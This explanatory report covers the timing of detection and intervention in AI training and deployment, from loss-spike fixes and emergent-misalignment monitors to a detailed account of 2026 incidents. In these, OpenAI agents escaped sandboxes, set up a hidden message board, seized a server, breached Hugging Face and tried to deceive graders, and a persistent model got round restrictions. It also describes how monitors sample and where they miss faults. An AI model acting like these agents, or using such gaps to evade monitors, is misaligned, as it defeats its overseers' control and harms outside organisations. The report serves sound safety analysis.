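*Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on a model unrelated to K2-Horizon, describes a correction tied to such a signal. Attention scores determine how strongly a model links one word to another. In a medium-sized test run, the largest quickly exceeded 1,000, a level that usually leads to instability. The team therefore added a rule called QK-Clip, which checks each attention head, a unit that computes its own set of scores, after every update:

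1. Find the head's largest score, *S*.
2. If *S* is above 100, calculate *γ* = 100/*S*.
3. Shrink the two sets of weights that produce the scores so that their product falls by the factor *γ*. For *S* = 200, *γ* is 0.5, and the standard version multiplies each set by √0.5, or about 0.71.

About 12.7% of the heads triggered the rule at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards. The model finished training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. False alarms also seem to do little harm. In a small test, lowering the limit to 30 made the rule easier to trigger but hardly affected the loss. Because the correction is so mild, an operator can act on weak evidence at every update.

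Prevention has replaced rollback in some large runs but not in others. The largest *K2-Horizon* model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, almost as many as Kimi K2, and needed 40 rollbacks. Clipping attention scores doesn't prevent every kind of instability. *Musec* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the loss of a small model still oscillated under Kimi K2's algorithm at a high learning rate.

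### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure but take time to save. If each save takes *C* minutes and failures occur every *μ* minutes on average, *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives the share of time lost with an interval of *T* minutes as

*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*μ*)

The second part arises because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. This is the same trade-off as for inspections, so the best interval is again a square root, *T* = √(2*Cμ*). Young published this rule in 1974 and Daly later refined it. With a one-minute save and a failure every 180 minutes, it gives √360, or about 19 minutes:

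| Interval | Time spent saving | Work lost | Total overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 20.0% | 1.4% | 21.4% |
| 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) also accounts for restart time. Even with a ten-minute restart, its formula lengthens the best checkpoint interval only to about 20.5 minutes.

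Late detection has a much larger effect. If every fault stays hidden for an hour, each one destroys another 60 minutes of work, which adds 60/180, or 33%, to the overhead, whatever the checkpoint interval. The operator also has to keep older checkpoints, because those saved during the hidden hour contain the fault. With a 19-minute interval, the last fault-free checkpoint may be the fifth most recent. Saxena and colleagues conclude that if detection is very slow, the interval should be at least as long as the detection delay, whereas the 2013 analysis keeps the square-root rule. Both can be right if the first conclusion applies when only the latest checkpoint is available and the second applies when older ones are also available.

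A warning of a hardware failure can be useful even when it is often wrong. *Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies* (2012) finds that catching most failures matters far more than avoiding false alarms. If an extra save takes one minute and a save just before a crash preserves about 9.5 minutes of work on average, as in the example, saving is worthwhile when the chance of a crash is above roughly 11%. For a loss spike, though, a last-minute save may preserve a model that has already become unstable.

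### What a log can't show without a comparison run

A training log doesn't show what would have happened without a rollback. Of the 40 deep rollbacks in the *K2-Horizon* run, 35 followed a spike, and some of those spikes might have passed on their own. On the training path the team kept, half of the spikes in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer, but the team had already discarded many of the worst ones. Another 184 spikes, 69% of that phase's total, occurred on discarded paths. This count includes the same spike each time it recurred after a restart, so it doesn't mean that rollback prevented 69% of the instability.

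To measure the benefit of rolling back, a team could roll back some runs after a spike and let others continue from the same checkpoint. Letting one spike run on for 500 steps would take up about 0.24% of the first phase. The Kimi K2 team likewise had no full-size run without QK-Clip, so we can't tell from its log how many spikes the rule prevented.

Smaller experiments can make it easier to separate causes. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models with the same random seeds and found that adding adjustable scaling factors to the normalisation layers greatly reduced brief spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports jumps in loss that didn't reverse on their own. The jumps recurred when the researchers shuffled the data into different orders, which is evidence that a single bad batch didn't cause them.

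The loss can fail to show a serious change in what a model can do. One of the smaller *K2-Horizon* models dropped about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning without a corresponding spike in the loss, and recovered by the next tested checkpoint. Monitoring a model's behaviour during training therefore requires separate tests.

### When emergent misalignment appears

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a narrower task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Such fine-tuning runs may take only a few dozen steps, so researchers can do extra runs for comparison.

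Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model scored the results. Only two models became significantly more misaligned than their copies with both random seeds, and three more did so with one seed. For those seven runs, the table gives the last of the 40 steps at which a checkpoint showed no significant misalignment and, in brackets, how much of the coding task the model had learned by then:

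| Model | Last safe step, first seed | Last safe step, second seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 (96.6%) | 12 (75.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 (93.3%) | 8 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Never significantly misaligned | 28 (87.2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Never significantly misaligned | 32 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Never significantly misaligned | 36 (98.5%) |

Stopping at the last safe step kept 93% of the learning on average, so most of the useful learning happened before the misalignment became measurable. But no fixed stopping point would suit every run, because changing only the seed moved the last safe step for Qwen3-235B from 24 to 12. An operator would have to test checkpoints during training. The figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because a checkpoint counts as safe if the test finds no significant difference, and the test can miss a small change.

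Stopping early didn't always remove the underlying weakness. When given prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its copy trained on secure code.

### Internal signals and behavioural tests

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether misalignment that emerges during finetuning shows up in a model's internal activity before it shows up in its answers. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find a direction for each trait, they compared the model's activity when it was told to show the trait and when it was told to do the opposite. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its activity had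 moved along the seven directions. The monitor used a statistical model to predict from these measurements what share of answers would be misaligned, and raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%.

The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, all from datasets it hadn't seen. A monitor based on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. But the internal signal rarely came before the behavioural test raised the alarm. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it came first in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four, with an average lead of 0.4 steps. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings.

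The monitor's main advantage is that it takes fewer resources than the full behavioural test, so an operator can run it at every checkpoint and use the full test only after an alarm. But it needs recalibration when training changes. On one larger model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4% afterwards. It also missed about a fifth of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on. In that case, the internal change levelled off within 10 steps instead of building up over about 60, so a check every 10 steps left little chance of catching it early.

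The measured onset of misalignment also depends on the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate varies with the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. If 5% of answers are misaligned at step 30 and 9% at step 40, a 4% threshold puts the onset at step 30, while a 6% threshold puts it at step 40. That 10-step difference is far larger than the internal signal's average lead.

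### Reversing the change with further training

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) used narrow fine-tuning to make models misaligned, then trained them on aligned examples. A small number of these examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. This is evidence against a general rule that late correction takes a lot of work. If the operator notices the problem before release, a short round of further training may take less work than testing every checkpoint to catch it early.

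The result is weaker evidence that the repair lasts. Superficial differences between the datasets caused part of the rapid reversal. After the researchers removed these differences without changing the meaning of the data, the models could still become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Further narrow training can therefore make a recovered model misaligned again, so the operator has to repeat the behavioural tests after each round of training.

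## Records of deployed and internally tested systems: how long detection and response took

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to their test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI later published a technical report that gives the times of many of the events to the minute, so readers can work out how long OpenAI took to notice the problem and stop it.

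Much less is recorded about other cases. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had withdrawn its staff's access to an unusually persistent model after the model got round several restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's cases dated back to April, and the company disclosed them on 30 July.

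| Case | Fault began | First notice or alarm | Action | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet | 12 and 26 May | Around 26 May | Server offline on 5 July | About six weeks of further activity |
| OpenAI agents take over a shared server | 26 June | 27 June | Server offline on 5 July | Outage on 4 July |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the runs on 19 July | Agents run code on 41 servers and copy private data |
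| Model in training at OpenAI reaches the internet | September | Within 15 minutes | Human review three minutes later, then an 11-day pause in training | Live internet access |
| Persistent model at OpenAI | By June 2026 | Undated | Staff lose access for a time | Public post that others copied |
| Anthropic's models | April | Undated | Disclosure on 30 July | Breaches at three organisations |

For Anthropic, the gap of at least three months ends with the public disclosure. Anthropic must have found the first breach before then, so its detection delay was shorter than the gap.

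### Signals between May and early July

OpenAI runs many tests and training tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated computers with restricted network access. In the spring of 2026, agents in these sandboxes could still reach a shared server that supplied software packages. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, using the server as a message board. On 26 May, agents also reached the internet through the server.

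Around that date, an internal team saw both forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI noticed the fault almost immediately if it began with the first internet access through the server, after two weeks if it began with the first message, and after five weeks if it began on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the server.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

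The agents kept sending so much traffic to the server that it failed late on 4 July. This time responders found the administrator-level takeover and took the server offline. They had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The leaders therefore decided whether to restart without the information that mattered most for that decision.

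The rebuild wiped the message board and closed the known routes into the server, but it did not change the models, so they kept what they had learned. The research model that later drove most of the attack had trained while the message board and the internet route were available, and OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to it. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and they had a new message board by that afternoon.

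This makes it doubtful that stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have prevented the breach by itself. OpenAI stopped and repaired the system on 5 July, but the repair held for less than three days. The same response a week earlier might only have made the second escape happen sooner. An earlier stop would have helped more if OpenAI had used the time to find out why agents with separate tasks were working together.

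Knowing about the breach also makes the decision of 27 June look worse than it may have at the time. A test of hacking skills produces activity that resembles an attack. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the advice or give the number of similar alarms that turned out to be harmless. If one in 200 such alarms led to a breach that a pause would prevent, pausing every time would be worthwhile only if a breach did more harm than 200 pauses. The stoppage after the outage, which lost about two days of evaluations, gives some idea of the harm done by one pause.

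OpenAI itself accepts that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

### Eleven days without an alarm

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The times below are in UTC, and the last column shows the time elapsed since the agents regained internet access.

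| Time | Event | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain internet access | 0 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 working Hugging Face credentials found in public | 57.6 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's systems first leak confidential data to an agent | 76.5 |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 88.0 |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 120.7 |
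| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | About 200 |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises an alarm | 276.0 |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the runs | 281.5 |

Detection took 276 hours and the response took 5.6 hours, so detection accounted for 98% of the delay. In the June server takeover, the response took longer than detection. The alarm came within about a day, but OpenAI didn't take the server offline until eight days later.

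If OpenAI had responded as quickly as it did on 19 July, an alarm at any point in the first 70 hours would have let it start stopping the runs before the first leak. A daily check would have been frequent enough, provided that whoever made it read the right records and recognised the problem. There was much less time after the leak. An agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server 11.5 hours after it, and in under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one place to controlling several groups of machines. A daily check could have missed that whole period.

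According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active during these evaluations. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It hadn't monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face had noticed the attack and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alarm two days later concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and nothing at first connected it to Hugging Face.

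On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This discovery came nine days after the first leak and might have taken longer if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone.

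### What happened between the alarm and the stop

The 5.6 hours on 19 July were short compared with the time before the alarm, but agents still did harm in that time. At 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account. Under a rule OpenAI adopted later, a pause is expected if staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. With that rule in place, the agents would have had to stop about two hours before they read the secrets.

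The responders may have had trouble applying such a rule that day, because they linked the alarm to ExploitGym only after it sounded. To act within half an hour, they would have needed to know which runs to pause or be able to stop a large group at once. OpenAI says it is now building tools to halt evaluations by type of task or agent.

Stopping the runs was only the start of the intervention. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main one. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more saved version. The response delay was 5.6 hours when measured to the first attempt to stop the runs, but ten days when measured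 to the removal of every related model from use.

### Failures to watch, to recognise and to act

A faster detector would have helped at only some points in this history:

| Date | What OpenAI had | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team that saw the message board and internet access | Recognition of how serious they were |
| 27 June | An alarm and a largely correct diagnosis | A decision to stop the evaluation |
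| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken over the server | Knowledge of the message board among those in charge |
| 8 to 18 July | Records of what the agents did | A monitor reading the records for misaligned behaviour |

Only the last row mainly shows a failure to monitor. More alarms in May or early July would have gone to people who already had evidence and either didn't see its importance or didn't act on it. If most of those alarms were about harmless activity, they might have made its importance harder to recognize.

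When OpenAI later reviewed the research model's training, it found another sign that nobody there had been looking for. Agents had probed their surroundings more and more often as training went on, and sharing data through unauthorised channels had become much more common. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, argues that the trend wasn't well hidden and that reasonable monitoring would have caught the incident.

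An operator who could watch only some of the ExploitGym runs would probably have done well to choose long attempts at tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 such tasks out of 898. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task.

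Most of this account comes from OpenAI alone. The company asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the breach but not the sighting in May, the decision of 27 June, the response to the outage or the events of 19 July. OpenAI's version of those events is unflattering enough to be credible in outline, but the outside reviewers didn't check whether it is complete.

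### The August pause and the September escape

After the incident, OpenAI first paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

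OpenAI took these measures in response to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might have critical hacking abilities. The pause therefore doesn't show how much delay the company would accept because of an incident alone. OpenAI describes the cost and delay to its research as great but gives no figure.

In September, a model in training found a gap in its restrictions and reached the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later, while the run was still going. Those 18 minutes don't include the time it took to reach a decision or stop the run.

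Detection was roughly a thousand times faster than in July, but the two cases differ in other ways, and a single success is little evidence of how often the system works. Published detection times also tend to overstate how well monitors work, because the records can't include faults that no monitor or person has found. Still, this is better evidence than a test on past data, because the monitors were already running when the fault occurred and the outcome was not yet known.

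The case also shows that the August work had not closed every route to the internet. The work visibly improved detection but not containment. It may also have blocked other escapes, but a record of incidents wouldn't include those.

OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The response was disruptive even though the alarm was quick. Early detection limited what this one model could do outside, but OpenAI still had to find out whether other models could use the same kind of gap.

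### Replaying the July records

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the expanded system and tests of it on recorded incidents. In one test, OpenAI replayed the July activity with the new monitors running. Business Today reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

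If the response had then taken 5.6 hours, as on 19 July, OpenAI would have begun stopping the runs at least a day before the breach. The replay therefore supports the claim that there would have been enough time, but it can't show that the responders would have used it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, they had an alarm and let the evaluation continue.

The 30 minutes probably count from one of the later escapes, on 9 July. OpenAI's timeline puts the agents on the internet 76.5 hours before Hugging Face's systems first leaked data. An alarm half an hour after they got online would have come about 76 hours before the breach, much earlier than "more than 30" hours suggests.

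The Tribune quotes OpenAI as believing that responders could have stopped the activity "well before our models were able to access external services". Agents were already running code in a customer's software at Modal, another cloud company, by 08:30 UTC on 9 July. If the simulated alarm came later than that, it would have been in time to protect Hugging Face but too late to prevent all outside access.

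Testing a monitor on a known incident also makes success more likely. OpenAI reports that, during its investigation, it used hindsight to improve its review of past reasoning so that it better detected the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. If the monitors in the replay include those improvements, the test shows that OpenAI has learned from this incident, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would detect an unfamiliar one. To estimate false alarms as well, OpenAI would have to run the same monitors on ordinary evaluations from the same weeks and count how often they alerted someone.

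Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared, but outside groups have tested the safeguards. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on this and found weaknesses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. Such testing is more demanding than a replay because the testers can look for behaviour that the monitors' designers didn't expect.

### A persistent model that OpenAI withdrew

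OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the company removed its own staff's access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. When a restriction blocked previous models, they usually stopped and reported back, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to an internal chat channel. Under the benchmark's public rules, participants post to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published its method. A monitor that noticed its repeated attempts to get out during that hour could have intervened before anything became public.

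OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. The harm was small because the leaked information was a useful training method, but a leaked password or private document would spread in the same way.

Other incidents involved steps that each looked acceptable but together produced something nobody would have approved. After pausing access, OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory instead of judging one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it. If the alarm was false, the user can let the work continue, which limits the disruption if the user is there to answer.

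To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The model could respond to being interrupted, which made the test more realistic in that respect than replaying recordings. But the model didn't always repeat its original misconduct, so it was harder to tell whether a safeguard had prevented an action or the model had done something else.

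The severity ratings also deserve some caution. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to stop on a shared machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The result was harmless only by luck, and a monitor that misses such a command may also miss one that runs.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt less often. It gives no figures for needless interruptions, so we can't calculate a disruption rate. The pause also set back OpenAI's own work. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it a good sign for safety that the company took down a popular system despite this.

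### Routine monitoring

OpenAI has used a model to monitor its internal coding agents by reading the complete record of each session, including the agent's reasoning. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents* reports that the model assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session ending and alerts safety and security staff if it finds a possible problem.

Those 30 minutes begin when the session ends, so the full detection delay can be much longer. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a six-hour session, the alarm may come more than six hours later. That is still soon enough to correct faulty code before release, but it can't stop a data leak.

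The newer system checks more often. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, for frontier reinforcement learning and internal coding agents, a model reviews the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes, which matters most for agents that work for hours without ending a turn.

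For other work, the small classifiers in OpenAI's staged system choose what to pass on for review. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, which causes more false alarms. It also sends on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, in case they miss a new kind of fault. If each faulty episode has an independent 5% chance of selection, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is about 50% with 14 episodes and 90% with 45. The random sample can therefore reveal a repeated fault but offers little protection against a single severe one.

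According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change a run. A trend of this kind went unnoticed during the training of the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

There is little public evidence on how much the routine monitors miss. A commenter in *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, a discussion of OpenAI's coding-agent monitor, notes that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently, plus other behaviour, but calls this a low bar. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. With ten reports, for example, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Employees also tend to report what they can see, so their reports provide little evidence about how well the monitor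 catches misconduct that an agent tries to hide.

One of the monitor's developers replied that an agent would first have to work out how to evade it, and that the agent's reasoning would probably reveal the plan. The July records give this some support. The agents sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to deceive the automated graders. According to OpenAI, they described these attempts openly in their reasoning, and where it found that they had tried to alter records of their actions, the logs its monitors read were unchanged. But the agents were mostly trying to fool graders, so the records contain little evidence about agents that try to evade a monitor.

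## Written rules and working procedures for timing an intervention

A written rule can specify who receives an alarm, how long they may spend assessing it and what happens if they can't decide. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff had an alarm and a largely correct diagnosis, but the evaluation continued. The company announced a rule for such cases on 18 August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face.

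### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The rule builds on OpenAI's staged monitoring system, in which small classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. OpenAI describes three stages:

1. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system brings such activity to light.
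2. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it raises an alert of the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams.
3. If those teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Since 7 August, it has required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools.

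The first half hour is a target for the monitoring system, and the second is a limit on the people who respond. Neither includes the time before the system detects anything or the time it takes to carry out the pause. In July, those intervals were longer than the ones the rule covers, so a team could follow the rule and still leave a fault running for much more than an hour.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that responders are "required" to pause. OpenAI itself says "expected", which leaves room for exceptions. The company doesn't say who could grant one or what evidence would allow the work to resume.

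Responders have to decide whether the alert is false, which is a narrower question than whether the activity is serious. On 27 June, they confirmed that agents were misusing the server, so they could not have called the alert false. If it had counted as a highest-priority alert, the rule would have pointed to a pause even though the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue.

Clearing an alert also takes better evidence than innocent-looking reasoning from the model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its actual goals.

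### What a default to pause changes

A default affects only the alarms that reviewers neither confirm nor clear in time. Suppose a company gets 100 alarms, and after 30 minutes the reviewers have reached these conclusions:

| | Confirmed as faults | Cleared as false | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 real faults | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 90 false alarms | 0 | 63 | 27 |

The company stops four faults if undecided work continues by default. Pausing that work instead stops nine faults but also interrupts 27 sound runs. Stopping the five extra faults justifies those interruptions if a fault does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a needless pause. Neither default stops the fault that the reviewers wrongly cleared.

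The default also determines who suffers when reviewers are slow. If work continues during the review, the fault has more time to grow, while a pause holds up the research team and gives it a reason to provide more reviewers and clearer logs. That pressure may also lead reviewers to clear doubtful alerts as the half hour runs out. The company can check for this by recording the evidence for each cleared alert and having someone else review a sample.

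A pause can also be the default, even before anything has raised an alarm. When OpenAI strengthened its security requirements for Astra, it paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't yet meet them, without first having to find a fault in it.

### Stakes, reversibility and the level of monitoring

A half-hour review is too slow for some actions and unnecessary for others. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from September 2025, sets out how to tell them apart. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or refers the case to a person. Three factors determine how much of this an agent needs:

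| Factor | Closer monitoring | Lighter monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakes: how serious a failure could be | Access to financial data, effects on health, changes to critical code | Summaries, CVs, scheduling |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo it | Payments, deletions, sent messages | Work in a sandbox or test environment |
| Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do | Choosing and combining its own tools, memory that lasts between sessions | Fixed tools and workflows |

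The first two factors, stakes and reversibility, can suggest different times for a check. An agent that sends a meeting invitation can't unsend it, but a wrong invitation does little harm, so an occasional review afterwards is enough. A change to critical code has high stakes but remains reversible until the company puts it into use, so that is the natural time for a thorough check. A large payment is both serious and irreversible, so the check has to come before it.

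Partnership on AI recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single control catches every failure.

The sandbox entry in the table needs some caution. OpenAI's agents were working in a test environment when they broke into Hugging Face, and nobody could take back the data they had copied. So an operator should also ask what an agent could do if it got out of the sandbox.

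Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets and should base the choice on risk. Under their approach, an agent that summarises meetings would get less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications.

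They also recommend running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flags. Anthropic used this method to cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. But the heavier check never sees what the light one misses, so an operator should test the light check on the most serious faults first.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restricting what agents can do cannot replace monitoring them, because restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted. Companies can do both, and restrictions matter most when an alarm would come too late. They report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

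### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act leaves the exact timing to the organisations involved. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to:

- monitor the system and detect anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
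- disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 sets no time limit for noticing a fault, making a decision or stopping the system. It requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The requirement that the system stop in a safe state matters because an abrupt stop can itself do harm, for example if an agent has taken money from one account but hasn't yet paid it into another.

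When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 concerns the ability to stop a system, while Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to stop using them in some cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay", but the article sets no time limit in hours for either step.

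A deployer therefore doesn't have to prove a fault before suspending the system, which resembles OpenAI's default, but OpenAI's rule also covers cases where reviewers reach no conclusion. Under Article 26, the deployer must first have a reason for concern, so an unread alarm may lead to no action unless the deployer sets its own deadline.

### Declining attention and ignored alarms

People who watch for rare faults become less attentive over time, which is a problem for any procedure that depends on them. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count this decline among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to N. H. Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, in which people watched or listened for occasional signals. Their performance had clearly declined after the first half hour.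 A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

In a later experiment, people detected fewer targets and reacted more slowly as time went on. Thirty-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced both problems. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and that half of it occurs in the first 15. An operator who needs someone to watch an agent live should therefore plan short shifts, or have a program monitor the agent and alert a person.

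Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Klein and Feltmate describe early studies in which observers became more reluctant to report a signal, and others in which they became worse at recognising one. Observers may also stop looking for a while. The remedy depends on the cause. Asking reviewers to report weaker suspicions could offset reluctance, but it wouldn't help someone who has stopped looking.

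Rare faults are harder to catch. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, targets appeared in 2% to 36% of trials, and people caught a smaller share of them when they were rarer. Serious faults in AI systems may be far rarer than 2%.

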